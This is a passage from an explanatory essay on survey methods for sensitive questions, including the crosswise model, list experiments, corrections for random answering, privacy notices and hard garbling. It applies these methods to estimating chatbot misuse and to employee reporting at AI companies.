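With p = 0.75, the company would estimate that (0.275 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 5%, of its users are fraudsters. If a direct question had correctly given 0%, anyone making the usual comparison would take the extra five points as evidence that people lie when asked directly.

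More generally, if a share r of users answer at random and the rest follow the instructions honestly,

expected estimate = (1 − r)q + r/2

Random answers pull the estimate towards 50% by the same amount however likely the harmless statement is to be true, so changing that statement does not help. They barely affect the estimate for something that half of all users have done, but they can account for most of the estimate for something rare.

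The same formula applies to a direct yes-or-no question. Guessing affects indirect questions more because their instructions are harder to follow, so more people guess. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) says the crosswise model has a reputation for being especially prone to this problem.

List experiments can go wrong in the same way. If the shorter list has four harmless items, random answers range from zero to four and average 2. On the longer list, which adds the sensitive item, they average 2.5. If 10% of each group answer at random, this adds 0.05 to the difference in means, so the estimated prevalence is again 5% when the true prevalence is zero.

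Newton's design happens to avoid this. Newton gave the longer-list group a combined answer, "0 or 7", to protect students for whom none or all of the seven statements were true, and counted it as zero. Both groups therefore had seven possible answers with the same average.

Nguyen and Goto had no such protection. If 10% of their students answered at random, the corrected estimate would fall from 23.7% to about 21%, still more than twice the direct figure. Random answers should also have inflated the estimate from their list about future intentions, yet that estimate closely matched the one from the direct question. Carelessness is therefore less likely to be the main explanation for the gap in admitted cheating, though the comparison is weak because the standard errors are 7 points.

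### What happens when researchers know the truth

Settling whether indirect questions give truer answers requires comparing people's answers with what they actually did. Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2005), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, combined six studies that could do this for individuals. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response, compared with 49% with other methods. They also analysed 32 studies that only compared methods, and found that randomised response had a greater advantage on more sensitive topics.

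Randomised response helped, but more than a third of answers were still wrong. Even that result may overstate the method's accuracy. If everyone in the sample has done the act, for example because the researchers recruited people who had been arrested for drunk driving, a random "yes" counts as correct and no false positive can occur.

*A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas, 2023) compared crosswise and direct estimates for 141 items from 33 publications. The crosswise estimates were 4.9 points higher on average. If 10% of people answered at random, that would produce almost exactly the same gap for a very rare behaviour, so the average alone can't show whether the higher estimates came from honesty or carelessness. The gap was smaller in samples of the general population than in highly educated groups such as students. Perhaps educated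 people understand the procedure better and so trust it more, in which case the method would work less well for a company surveying all its users.

The evidence on lists is similar. A review of 30 years of list experiments by Blair and colleagues found that the bias in direct questions is typically under ten points and in some fields close to zero. An earlier and smaller review by Tourangeau and Yan (2007), *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, found that lists increased admissions mainly among students. The two studies of cheating with AI both surveyed students, and their gaps of 13 and 14 points are large by these standards. But the standard errors are about 7 points, so chance could have inflated either gap.

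Indirect questions did well in a test against an official vote count. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure. The direct question clearly understated the vote against it, while a list experiment and randomised response came much closer. But about 58% of the state's voters had rejected the measure, and random answers hardly shift an estimate so near to half. A method that did well in this test could still give a badly wrong estimate of misuse if only 2% of users misused AI.

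Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More Is Not Always Better*, had 6,505 people on an online work platform play dice games in which they could cheat, then asked them whether they had. They compared the answers with what the players had done, so they could detect both cheats who were missed and honest players who were wrongly counted as cheats. The forced-response and unrelated-question designs did not reduce wrong answers compared with a direct question. The crosswise model missed fewer cheats but counted more honest players as cheats, so it was no more accurate overall. Someone comparing only the total rates of reported cheating would have mistaken those extra false positives for more cheats admitting what they had done.

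Someone who cheats at dice online has much less to lose than an engineer who fears dismissal. Hiding individual answers may therefore help more in serious cases than it did here, as the 2005 meta-analysis suggests. But it may also backfire. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that methods for reducing social desirability bias sometimes confuse people or make a topic seem more sensitive. For example, a user who has to toss two coins before answering a question about chatbots may well wonder why the company is asking.

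Concealment also helps less when people are hiding something from themselves. Imas argues that randomised response protects people from outside sanctions, but that flipping a coin does not make it easier for them to admit to themselves that they cheated.

### Detecting and correcting false positives

The most informative check is to include a statement that cannot be true of anyone. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, used the crosswise model to ask about receiving a donated organ and having Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Hardly any of their respondents could have experienced either, yet the estimated prevalence was as high as 8%.

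The chatbot company could ask about using a chatbot that does not exist, paired with a birthday as before. If everyone follows the instructions, 25% will tick "exactly one". If 27.5% do, the estimated prevalence of the impossible act, z, is 5%, which means that about 10% of users are answering at random. The company can then correct its estimate for fraud:

corrected estimate = (estimate − z) / (1 − 2z)

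Correcting an estimate of 9.5% gives (0.095 − 0.05) / 0.9, or 5%. Atsusaka and Stevenson (2023) base their method on this idea in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*.

The correction assumes that people guess equally often on both statements and that guessers tick each box half the time. If users skim the question about the invented chatbot but carefully read the one about fraud, the correction will remove too much. It also doesn't correct for users who understand the question and deliberately tick the safer box. It makes the estimate less precise as well, because z is noisy. For 2,000 users in this example, the standard error rises from 2.0 to 3.0 points.

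The extended crosswise model lets the company detect a different kind of carelessness, always ticking the first box, which the plain version can't detect. Half the users see a harmless statement that is true of 25% of people, and the other half see its opposite, which is true of 75%. If everyone follows the instructions, the shares ticking "exactly one" in the two groups should add up to 100%. Users who always tick the first box push the total away from 100%. Users who tick at random leave the total unchanged, because half of them tick "exactly one" in each group. The test therefore can't detect random answering, and the extended model still needs a separate correction for it.

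In a list experiment, the company can add a statement that is false for everyone to the shorter list, so that both groups see the same number of items. Random answers then have the same average in both groups and no longer produce an apparent prevalence when the true one is zero. They still dilute the estimate, so if 10% of people guess, a true prevalence of 5% would come out as 4.5%. *Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies list experiments to language models, uses a related check. It adds a false scientific statement to the list to test whether a longer list changes the count regardless of what the extra item is about.

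Attention checks try to identify individual careless respondents. Newton asked students which of five AI tools they had used, though all five were invented, and also gave them a practice list on which only "I am a living human being" was true. In a pilot, many students answered "5" to the practice list, apparently because they entered the position of the true statement, which was fifth, instead of the number of true statements. The whole estimate depended on students understanding this format, and without the check their mistake would have gone unnoticed. Newton reworded the instructions and added an example.

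Newton excluded only students who failed both checks, so the results could still include someone who misread the practice list. A stricter rule would remove more of these people but leave a sample of careful readers, who may use AI differently from everyone else. Researchers can't use the impossible statement to decide whom to exclude, because under the crosswise model either box may be the correct answer, depending on the birthday. They can use it only to find out how many people are guessing.

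### When an indirect question beats a direct one

The table below compares the total error of a direct question with that of the crosswise model, again combining bias and standard error. It assumes that half of the users who have done what the question asks about deny it when asked directly, and that 10% of users answer the crosswise question at random while the rest answer honestly. The last column uses the correction based on an impossible statement.

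| True prevalence | Users surveyed | Direct question | Crosswise, uncorrected | Crosswise, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 0.5 points | 5.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 1% | 20,000 | 0.5 points | 4.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 5% | 2,000 | 2.5 points | 4.9 points | 3.0 points |
| 5% | 20,000 | 2.5 points | 4.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2,000 | 10.0 points | 3.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 20% | 20,000 | 10.0 points | 3.1 points | 0.9 points |

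How common the behaviour is matters most. At a prevalence of 20%, the crosswise model does better than direct questioning even without a correction. With a correction, it is worth using in a survey of 2,000 users if at least one in eight of those who have done the act would deny it when asked directly. At a prevalence of 5%, that threshold rises to about three in five, compared with two in five if nobody answers at random. Surveying 20,000 users lowers the three-in-five threshold to about one in five.

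When only 1% of people have misused AI, a direct question has a smaller error than an indirect one, even though it misses half of them. For misuse this rare, a company will generally need another source of evidence.

The share of people who would deny something is the hardest of these quantities to know in advance. A company can roughly estimate it with a pilot that randomly assigns users to a direct or an indirect question and includes an impossible statement in both versions. If the indirect estimate is still clearly higher after correction, people are probably denying things when asked directly. If the gap disappears, the company can use the direct question and avoid a much larger survey.

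Either way, the question should describe a specific act. "I handed in text that a chatbot wrote" leaves less to interpretation than "I cheated with AI". Much of the gap in Newton's survey may have come from students who did not know whether what they had done counted as cheating.

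## Telling people what will happen to what they disclose

Users will want to know what will happen to their answers before they answer honestly, however carefully a company words its questions. The company has to decide how much to tell them and which promises it can keep.

### Risk and uncertainty

Suppose a user knows that the survey file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking with their name on it, and that a leak would cost them $10,000. This is a risk, because the user knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Answering costs them $10 on average, so a $20 gift card might make it worthwhile.

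Real users can rarely make this calculation. They don't know which employees will read their answers, whether the company will compare them with its chat logs, or what a future owner might do with them. They face uncertainty because they can't put a probability on any of these outcomes, and some of the dangers may never occur to them. Better security reduces the risk of a leak, but users remain uncertain unless the company also explains what it will do with the answers.

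### Paying to decide later

People often say they value their privacy and then give it up for very little. In one experiment, nearly 90% of participants said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their name and address for a loyalty card. Researchers call this the privacy paradox. A common explanation is that the temptation of an immediate reward outweighs a harm that may come later. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* that people are instead responding sensibly to uncertainty.

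The two explanations make different predictions. People who know they are easily tempted will pay to commit themselves in advance, as a gambler might leave credit cards at home, while people who lack information will pay to keep their options open until they know more.

To test this, Cofone asked 357 Americans in an online survey for demographic details, an email address and their favourite Starbucks drink. They could then choose a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink. They could also wait a week to choose, when an email would tell them more about the website. All vouchers arrived on the same date, regardless of when people chose.

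One group could wait for free. For another, waiting reduced both vouchers by $1, and for a third, deciding immediately did.

| Group | Private voucher now | Public voucher now | Decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting is free (119 people) | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 (118 people) | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding now costs $1 (120 people) | 10% | 29% | 61% |

14% of people still waited when waiting cost a dollar, and 10% still chose the private voucher at once when deciding immediately cost a dollar, which Cofone counts as paying to commit. That difference is small enough to be chance. Cofone gives more weight to how much each charge changed people's choices. Charging for an immediate decision raised the share who waited by 39 percentage points, while charging for waiting lowered it by only seven, which was not statistically significant. Cofone concludes that people value flexibility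 more than commitment, and that uncertainty therefore explains more of their behaviour than temptation does.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In the third group, waiting paid a dollar more and delayed nothing, so people who cared only about money also had a reason to wait. The share who decided immediately also had further to fall, since 78% decided immediately when waiting was free and 22% waited. Charging for an immediate decision cut the 78% by 39 points, or half, while charging for waiting cut the 22% by seven points, or a third. The two effects differ much less as proportions than as percentage points.

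Cofone also did not vary the uncertainty itself, since all three groups expected the same further information. More than half of those who could have waited for free chose immediate publication. They may not have cared, because a favourite drink is hardly sensitive information.

The experiment shows that taking a small reward for personal data can be rational, and that some people want more information before they decide. If Cofone is right, privacy law should rely less on nudges and more on clear explanations and a right to have data erased later. A survey designer could apply the same idea by giving people time to decide.

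### Stating the odds and naming the harm

*Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation* (Couper, Singer and colleagues, 2010) describes mailing questionnaires to 8,000 Americans. The researchers expected that telling people how small the risk of disclosure was would reassure them. Every cover letter promised confidentiality. Most also gave the chance that someone would connect the recipient's name with their answers, either one in ten or one in a million. Half of these letters listed possible consequences, such as a partner finding out about an affair. The table shows the share of people who returned the questionnaire.

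| Stated chance of exposure | Harms listed | No harms listed |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 24.0% | 31.9% |
| One in a million | 28.7% | 29.9% |
| None stated | Not tested | 28.6% |

When the letter listed no harms, telling people they had a one in ten chance of exposure made no detectable difference to whether they replied. Listing the harms reduced the return rate from about 31% to 26%. It may also have made people notice the odds, because the gap of nearly five points in the "harms listed" column is larger than chance would usually produce. But the team's own test, which combined letters with and without harms, found no significant effect of the odds.

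The topic mattered more than either. About 20% of people returned questionnaires on sex or money, compared with 37% for leisure or work. Couper and colleagues suggest that a sensitive topic already makes people think of harm, especially if they have done something illegal or disapproved of. The sample probably included too few such people for the researchers to detect any special reaction to the odds.

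The stated chance of a leak had a small effect on people's willingness to donate personal data in an online experiment with 1,696 US citizens. In *The Social Dilemma of Big Data*, Hillebrand and Hornuf (2021) asked participants to imagine donating data to help develop a digital assistant that would benefit the environment or public health. On a scale from 1 to 100, their average willingness was 57.6 when the chance of a leak was 0.001%, 52.4 at 10% and 52.9 at 20%. Participants apparently distinguished between almost no risk and some risk, but not between 10% and 20%. The low-risk version was also confusing, because it equated 0.001% with one person in 1,000, which is 0.1%.

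Feri, Giannetti and Jentzsch (2016), in *Disclosure of personal information under risk of privacy shocks*, studied disclosure under a real risk of exposure. They gave 228 people in a Berlin laboratory a logic test and told each of them privately whether they had scored in the top or bottom half. Participants could then buy a €4 shopping voucher for €3 anonymously, or for €1 if they gave their name and result. Those who gave them faced a one in four chance that the experimenter would read both aloud to the group. Over half of the top scorers gave their name and result, but fewer than a third of the low scorers did.

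The experiment then offered a second voucher on the same terms. Some participants first learned whether a data breach had affected their earlier purchase. This had no bearing on the risk in the second round, but only 33% of low scorers who heard of a breach disclosed again, compared with 84% of similar people who received no breach notices. However, the published proportions imply that the 33% is one person out of three. The reluctance of low scorers in the first round is much better evidence, and it suggests that people with something to hide respond to danger.

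### Cues that have little to do with danger

A survey's appearance can affect what people admit. John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011), in *Strangers on a Plane*, asked 200 students at Carnegie Mellon University whether they had done things such as driving drunk, trying cocaine or reading someone else's email. One group saw an official-looking page with the university's crest, another saw a plain page, and a third saw a page titled "How BAD Are U???" with a cartoon devil. The average share of "yes" answers was 17% on the official page, 21% on the plain page and 28% on the devil page. A separate group of students had rated the devil page much less secure than the official one.

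A later experiment with 769 people tested whether the unprofessional devil page worked by keeping them from thinking about privacy. Half of them first practised spotting phishing emails, which try to steal personal information, while the other half looked at pictures of fish and guessed which were endangered. In the fish group, people again admitted more on the devil page (33%) than on the other page (29%). In the phishing group, people admitted the same amount on both pages.

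Nobody checked whether the admissions were true. A joke page may encourage boasting, although students who saw it did not report being more tempted to invent misdeeds. Even if every extra admission was honest, a company that copied the page would get answers by distracting people from a danger they would otherwise have considered.

Good news about privacy can also make people more cautious. In *Now that you mention it*, Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues (2017) gave 475 people one of three newspaper extracts, about Facebook making money from users' data, Dropbox and Microsoft adopting a privacy standard, or the health benefits of wearable devices, and then asked for personal details. People who read either privacy story were less likely to give their name or email address than those who read about wearables, and it made no significant difference whether the story was good or bad news. The stories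 did not affect how many people answered every question about matters such as age, income and debt.

### Why the experiments disagree

These experiments changed different things and measured different kinds of disclosure.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What people stood to lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cofone | The price of waiting | Privacy about a favourite drink | Many waited when it paid more |
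| Couper and colleagues, by mail | Topic, stated odds and named harms | Secrets about sex or money, in half the sample | Topic and named harms lowered returns; odds alone did not |
| Hillebrand and Hornuf | Stated odds of a leak | Nothing, as the donation was imaginary | Slightly less willing at 10% than at 0.001% |
| Feri and colleagues | News of a breach | Embarrassment in front of the group | Low scorers disclosed less throughout |
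| John and colleagues | The look of the page | Secrets about sex, drugs and crime | More admissions on the less secure-looking page |
| Marreiros and colleagues | A news story read beforehand | A name and email address | Fewer gave them after any privacy story |

Two differences between the experiments explain much of the disagreement. People reacted to danger when they could picture the harm, as the low scorers in Berlin could, but Couper's respondents saw only a probability of exposure and had no specific harm to picture. The experiments also tested different decisions. Someone may return a questionnaire and still lie in it, so a letter that doesn't change the return rate could still change the answers.

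None of these experiments varied whether people knew what would happen to their data while keeping the actual danger the same. A company could do this by telling a random half of its users exactly who will see their answers and giving the other half the usual vague paragraph. If it asked both groups something it could check in aggregate, such as whether they had ever received a warning for breaking the rules, it would also learn which group was more honest.

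Uncertainty may have a different effect when disclosure helps someone else. Ghaffar, Widjaja and Roider (2023), in *Towards a Theory to Explain the Effect of Uncertainty on Prosocial Data Disclosure*, interviewed 19 users of a Covid-19 contact-tracing app. They hypothesise that people disclose more when they are unsure how their decision will affect others. An engineer who can't tell whether a fault will hurt anyone might report it for this reason. The interviews suggested this hypothesis but did not test it. Hillebrand and Hornuf found that stating a larger social benefit did not make people more willing to donate data, but they told everyone the size of the benefit, so their result doesn't show whether uncertainty about it would.

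### Assurances that arouse suspicion

An assurance of confidentiality should make people more willing to answer, but it also reminds them that they might need protection. In two studies cited by John and colleagues (Frey 1986; Singer, Hippler and Schwarz 1992), people who received an assurance were less willing to complete a questionnaire than people who received none. In the 1992 experiments, more elaborate assurances also put people off more, apparently because they led people to expect threatening questions.

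A misuse survey should still include the assurance. Singer, Von Thurn and Miller reviewed the experiments in 1995 and found that assurances modestly improved responses to sensitive questions and made little difference to answers to other questions. An assurance may make people answering questions about leisure wonder why the researchers are so anxious about secrecy, but people answering questions about fraud are already worried.

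John and colleagues suggest that marketers could protect people's data without telling them it is protected. That might increase admissions but would be poor policy for a misuse survey. People with the most to lose could not tell a safe survey from a dangerous one, and those who answered would not have agreed to the actual terms. A short, specific assurance is a better compromise.

### What people make of differential privacy

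Describing a technical safeguard is harder, because people have to understand what it protects them from. Under local differential privacy, which the crosswise model satisfies, the company never holds the true answers. Under central differential privacy, the company collects them and adds noise only to the statistics it publishes. Both can keep published statistics from exposing anyone, but under the central version an employee, a hacker or a court could still get the true answers.

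*I need a better description* (2021) found that most people can't learn this difference from the usual explanations. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, government agencies, news outlets and academic papers, and wrote six typical versions. In two surveys, 2,424 people considered sharing their salary or medical records. They were more willing to share when they learned that particular leaks could not happen. The typical descriptions raised their expectations of protection, sometimes wrongly, but did not make them more willing to share.

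An earlier study by Xiong and colleagues, *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020), had found that promising differential privacy did increase willingness to share data. The researchers tested whether participants understood the description, showed it again to those who didn't, and excluded anyone who failed twice. Cummings and colleagues think this may explain why their results differed, since people outside a laboratory seldom get a second explanation. In *To share or not to share* (2023), people refused to share more often as the privacy parameter rose, which weakened the protection. So some people do use information about the strength of protection when researchers present it clearly.

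In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) tested a label like the nutrition table on a food packet. It showed whether hackers, police with a court order, employees, partner organisations and readers of published charts could each see the person's information. A survey of 698 people included five true-or-false questions about these groups. People who saw the label got about one more answer right than those who read the best explanation from earlier research. New text-only explanations brought no significant improvement.

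How well people thought they had understood was almost unrelated to how many questions they answered correctly, so asking "Is this clear?" is a poor test of a privacy notice. Many also wanted to know how the protection worked. Trust was higher when the label came with a short description of the process, but none of the explanations significantly changed how many people agreed to share.

Smart and colleagues warn against choosing the explanation that persuades the most people to share. A good explanation would help someone who fears the police see that they should refuse to share under the central version.

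The label needs careful wording if a company uses it for a crosswise question. Smart and colleagues assumed strong protection when they wrote, in their label for the local version, that police "will not be able to see your information". With a crosswise question, police with a court order would not see the true answer, but they would see the recorded one, which could still strengthen their suspicions.

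### What a company can truthfully promise

A company can promise not to volunteer people's answers to anyone, but a court can still demand them. In the United States, a party to a lawsuit can subpoena survey records, and a promise of confidentiality does not by itself stop a judge from enforcing the subpoena. Promising to delete the records helps only until a court orders the company to keep them. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI had told users it would remove deleted chats within 30 days. The duty to keep new conversations lasted until that September.

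A company also cannot honestly promise that hackers will never get in, but it can describe what they would find. That description is more useful to a frightened user than a general statement about taking security seriously.

Companies also change their policies. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The commission alleged that the company had promised not to rent out customers' details, rented them anyway, and then rewrote its policy and applied the new terms to people who had signed up under the old ones. A company can fix the terms that apply to each batch of survey answers, but users still have to trust it and any later owner to keep to those terms.

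American law protects some research records better than a company's promise could. The National Institutes of Health issues Certificates of Confidentiality for research that uses sensitive personal information. A certificate allows researchers to resist demands in court for participants' names and data. It doesn't override laws that require reporting of child abuse or infectious disease, for example, and participants can consent to disclosure. Researchers without federal funding can apply if their work concerns health. A university study of chatbots and self-harm might qualify, but a company's survey about fraud probably would not.

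The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports that hospitals and other health care providers prepare for approved patient safety organisations. Lawyers suing a hospital generally can't obtain these reports, though they can get the patient's ordinary medical records. A judge in a criminal case can order disclosure in limited circumstances. The act covers health care providers, so an AI company can't gain this protection by calling its records safety reports.

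Boston College learned how much it can matter to leave out a limit on confidentiality. From 2001, its Belfast Project recorded interviews with former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland. The interviewees signed agreements that restricted access to their recordings until their deaths unless they gave permission. The project director's contract with the college promised confidentiality only as far as American law allowed, but the interviewees' agreements did not mention this limit.

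In 2011, at the United Kingdom's request, the US government subpoenaed interviews connected with the 1972 murder of Jean McConville. A federal appeals court rejected the researchers' attempt to block the subpoenas, and the college had to hand over recordings. In 2014 prosecutors in Northern Ireland charged Ivor Bell over the murder and identified him as one of the interviewees. A court cleared him in 2019 after the judge excluded the recordings as evidence.

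Adding the legal limit to the agreements would have made the promise accurate but would not have protected anyone who still took part. The project depended on detailed personal stories, so it had to keep material that could identify the speakers. A survey that only counts misuse can avoid keeping such material.

### A model notice for an AI misuse survey

The notice below is for an online survey by a chatbot company that uses crosswise questions. The notice is true only if the company sends everyone the same link, does not log IP addresses, and asks for no written comments or personal details that could identify someone.

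| Notice | Reason |
|---|---|
| This survey asks about using chatbots in ways that break rules or harm people. | The topic lowered returns more than anything else Couper and colleagues varied, but people need to know it before they can agree to take part. |
| We do not store your name, account, email address or internet address with your answers. | A specific assurance should help on a sensitive topic. Keeping it to one sentence reduces the danger that it arouses suspicion. |
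| Our staff, a hacker or a court might get the answers, but the file will not show whose they are. | Smart and colleagues found that people understood protection better when they learned who could see what. Mentioning courts avoids Boston College's mistake. |
| Some questions combine your answer with a birthday that only you know, so nobody can be certain what you have done. | A short account of the process, together with its consequences, increased trust. "Certain" matters because an answer still gives a clue. |
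| We will publish only totals. We will not use your answers to suspend accounts or contact the police. | Users may know that the company does both of these things in response to chats. Hillebrand and Hornuf found that people were less willing to give data to private industry than to universities or government. |
| You can skip questions. If you would like time to decide, the link works until 30 June. | In Cofone's experiment, 22% put off their decision when waiting was free. |
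| After you send your answers, we cannot delete them, because we cannot tell which are yours. | Cofone recommends letting people change their minds. Anonymity prevents this here, so they need to know before they answer. |
| We will not change these terms for answers you have already sent. | Gateway Learning's customers had no such protection in practice. The company's lawyers should confirm that it can keep this promise. |

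The notice gives no odds of a leak, because the company can't calculate them reliably and people would probably ignore them. It also leaves out the term "differential privacy", which did not make people more willing to share in the study by Cummings and colleagues. It doesn't list possible harms such as prosecution or divorce. Leaving these out is fair only because the file contains no names and no answers that are certain to be true. If the company stored names with direct answers, people would need to know what could happen to them if the file leaked, even if fewer then took part.

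Before using the notice, the company should test it on a few hundred users with true-or-false questions such as "A court could use this survey to prove what I have done". If many get the answers wrong, the company should rewrite the notice, however many people agree to take part. It should also expect some users who understand the notice to decline.

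## Surveying employees who could be identified

An employer surveying its own staff usually can't hide each person among thousands, as a chatbot company surveying its users can. The employer knows its employees' names, managers and projects, and results for a single team may cover only a handful of people. Managers may also be able to narrow down who reported them without seeing the survey file. If an engineer reports that a manager deleted a safety test, and only four people had access to it, the manager already has a short list of suspects.

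Direct questions can fail badly in these conditions. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of Bangladeshi garment workers, conducted outside the workplace, in which 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment but only 1% said they had experienced it. For sexual harassment, the figures were 11% and 0%. Several people can witness the same incident, so the two rates need not match, but gaps this large suggest that victims kept quiet.

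### Why a coin toss may not protect staff

Chassang and Zehnder (2024) argue in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* that randomised response is, in theory, no better than asking directly.

In the coin-toss survey of engineers, suppose the coin tells someone who has seen no deletion to say "yes". The engineer gains nothing by saying it, and a vindictive manager might punish a recorded "yes". Nobody else can see the coin, so the safe answer is "no". If everyone in this position says "no", only those who saw a deletion and want to report it will still say "yes". A manager who realises this will treat every "yes" as an accusation, so the frightened witnesses will say "no" as well. They face the same choice as they would under a direct question, which is why Chassang and Zehnder call the two designs strategically equivalent.

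In hard garbling, the survey system rather than the employee randomizes the answers. Employees answer the question directly. The system records every "yes" as "yes", along with a fixed share of the "no" answers, such as one in five, chosen at random. If 300 engineers all answer "no", about 60 of their records will still read "yes". A manager who orders the team to answer "no" therefore can't tell from a recorded "yes" that anyone disobeyed.

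How much a "yes" reveals depends on how many people speak up. If g is the garbling rate and q is the share of staff who answer "yes", then

chance that a "yes" record is real = q / (q + g(1 − q))

With g at 0.2, the chance is about 5% when one employee in a hundred speaks up and 24% when six do. The first people to speak are therefore the best protected, whereas under randomised response they are the most exposed, because everyone else has stopped answering according to the coin toss.

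Boudreau and colleagues write the decision of someone with something to report as an inequality. The person speaks up if

B + (1 − g)(S − pK) ≥ 0

where B is the satisfaction of telling someone, S is the good that a recorded complaint does, p is the chance that the record leaks, and K is the cost of retaliation. K rises with the manager's confidence that the person really complained. A leak need not involve a thief, since the manager may also learn of the complaint when the company acts on it. The factor 1 − g is there because staying silent is no longer completely safe, as a silent person's record may read "yes" anyway.

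For example, suppose B is 2, S is 3, the chance of a leak is 10%, and the harm to the engineer from retaliation is 100 if the manager is certain and proportionally less if the manager is less sure. With a direct question, g is zero and the sum is 2 + 3 − 10 = −5, so the engineer stays silent. With hard garbling, if six in a hundred speak up, the expected harm from retaliation falls from 10 to 2.4. The sum is now 2 + 0.8 × (3 − 2.4), or about 2.5, so the engineer speaks up.

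Laboratory experiments supported only part of the theory. Chassang and Zehnder found that hard garbling drew out more information than direct questions, as predicted, but that randomised response worked better than predicted. Some participants also made false accusations, which slightly but persistently biased the estimates of how much each design helped. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2019) describes further experiments in which behaviour moved towards the theory's predictions once participants could learn from what had happened to others. So randomised response may work reasonably well in a single staff survey, then less well when the company repeats it and colleagues learn from each other's experiences.

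### Hard garbling in two Bangladeshi factories

Boudreau and colleagues ran the first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory. They worked with a clothing manufacturer that had more than 25,000 workers and whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated staff. According to its registration, *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations*, the trial took place in autumn 2021.

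Interviewers from a university research institute phoned 2,245 workers at two plants, outside working hours. They asked whether the worker's line supervisor had done anything on a list of threats in the past year, without asking which, and did the same for physical harassment and sexual harassment. The researchers randomly assigned workers to a direct question or to hard garbling at a rate of 20%. They also tested two other ways of building trust. Some interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies, and some left out the questions that identified the worker's team and supervisor.

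| | Threatening behaviour | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported under a direct question | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Rise under hard garbling | 4.5 points (45%) | 4.4 points (290%) | 4.8 points (271%) |
| Estimate from all hard-garbled interviews | 13.5% | 5.7% | 7.7% |

All three rises are much larger than chance would usually produce. The analysis covers 2,143 workers. It leaves out some of those interviewed, mainly because the researchers discarded 101 interviews by someone who had not followed the procedure for entering answers.

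Neither of the other two measures significantly increased reporting. Friendly conversation may have encouraged women to report sexual harassment and discouraged men, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Leaving out the team questions raised reports of physical harassment by 2.8 points, which could be chance, and barely changed reports of the other kinds. The lack of a clear effect is less surprising because the researchers had obtained the workers' phone numbers from the employer, so workers may have assumed that the researchers already knew who they were. Some evidence suggests that these measures help more when combined with hard garbling, but it is clear only for threats.

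Based on what workers said when asked directly, Boudreau and colleagues estimate that the company's own complaint channels would have detected sexual harassment of only 1.9% of workers, compared with the 7.7% who reported it under hard garbling.

The researchers also used the garbled answers to study teams. In 40% of teams, at least one worker reported sexual harassment, but only 8% of those teams had a second worker who reported it. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that victims are often isolated, and that a rule requiring two complainants would miss most cases. However, these figures cover only about seven workers per team, while the teams averaged 53. If 7.7% of all workers would report sexual harassment, an average team would have about four such workers, so victims who appeared isolated may have had teammates who were also harassed but whom the survey did not reach.

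### Protection or confusion

The three rises in Bangladesh are almost equal in percentage points, which is roughly the pattern careless answers produce. If 9% of workers under hard garbling had said "yes" or "no" at random, and the rest had answered as they would a direct question, each estimate would have risen by about four points.

Boudreau and colleagues tested whether workers understood the procedure with two true-or-false questions, and 8.8% got at least one wrong. Counting all of those workers as answering "no" still left rises of 3.6 to 3.8 points. The check is weak because the right answer to both questions was "true", so someone who agrees with everything would pass.

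The difference between men and women is better evidence against carelessness. Hard garbling raised reports of threats by 12 points among men and by three among women, although similar shares of both failed the check. About 40% of men would have had to answer at random to produce a 12-point rise. However, the estimate for men is imprecise because they were only a fifth of the sample.

Another possibility is that workers responded to the interviewer's reassurance and ignored the garbling. The script for hard garbling included the sentence "Our system is set up so that it's safe to report an issue." Immediately afterwards, interviewers asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. If the reassurance had made workers more trusting in general, they should have been more willing to report this too, but they weren't. Boudreau and colleagues still accept that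 they can't rule out this explanation.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) report in *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* that they have since replicated their main result in a community survey and a pilot. They then planned to survey 5,377 workers at several other factories, with reassurances as similar as possible for the direct and garbled groups, and to compare garbling rates of 1% and 20%. At 1%, if six workers in a hundred answer "yes", 86% of "yes" records are real, so workers who understand this should report less than at 20%. If they report just as much, even a little deniability may be enough for them, or they may not be thinking about the numbers.

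The trial also asks about fatal accidents at the factory, which the researchers can check against newspaper reports. A rise in reported deaths under hard garbling would point to false positives. The trial's registry entry, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026), gives March 2026 as the planned end date.

### What 300 engineers could tell a company

Suppose an AI company asks 300 engineers whether they have seen anyone hide or alter a safety result in the past year. It uses a garbling rate of 0.2, and 6% of the engineers answer "yes". The expected share of records that read "yes" is

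r = 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.2 = 0.248

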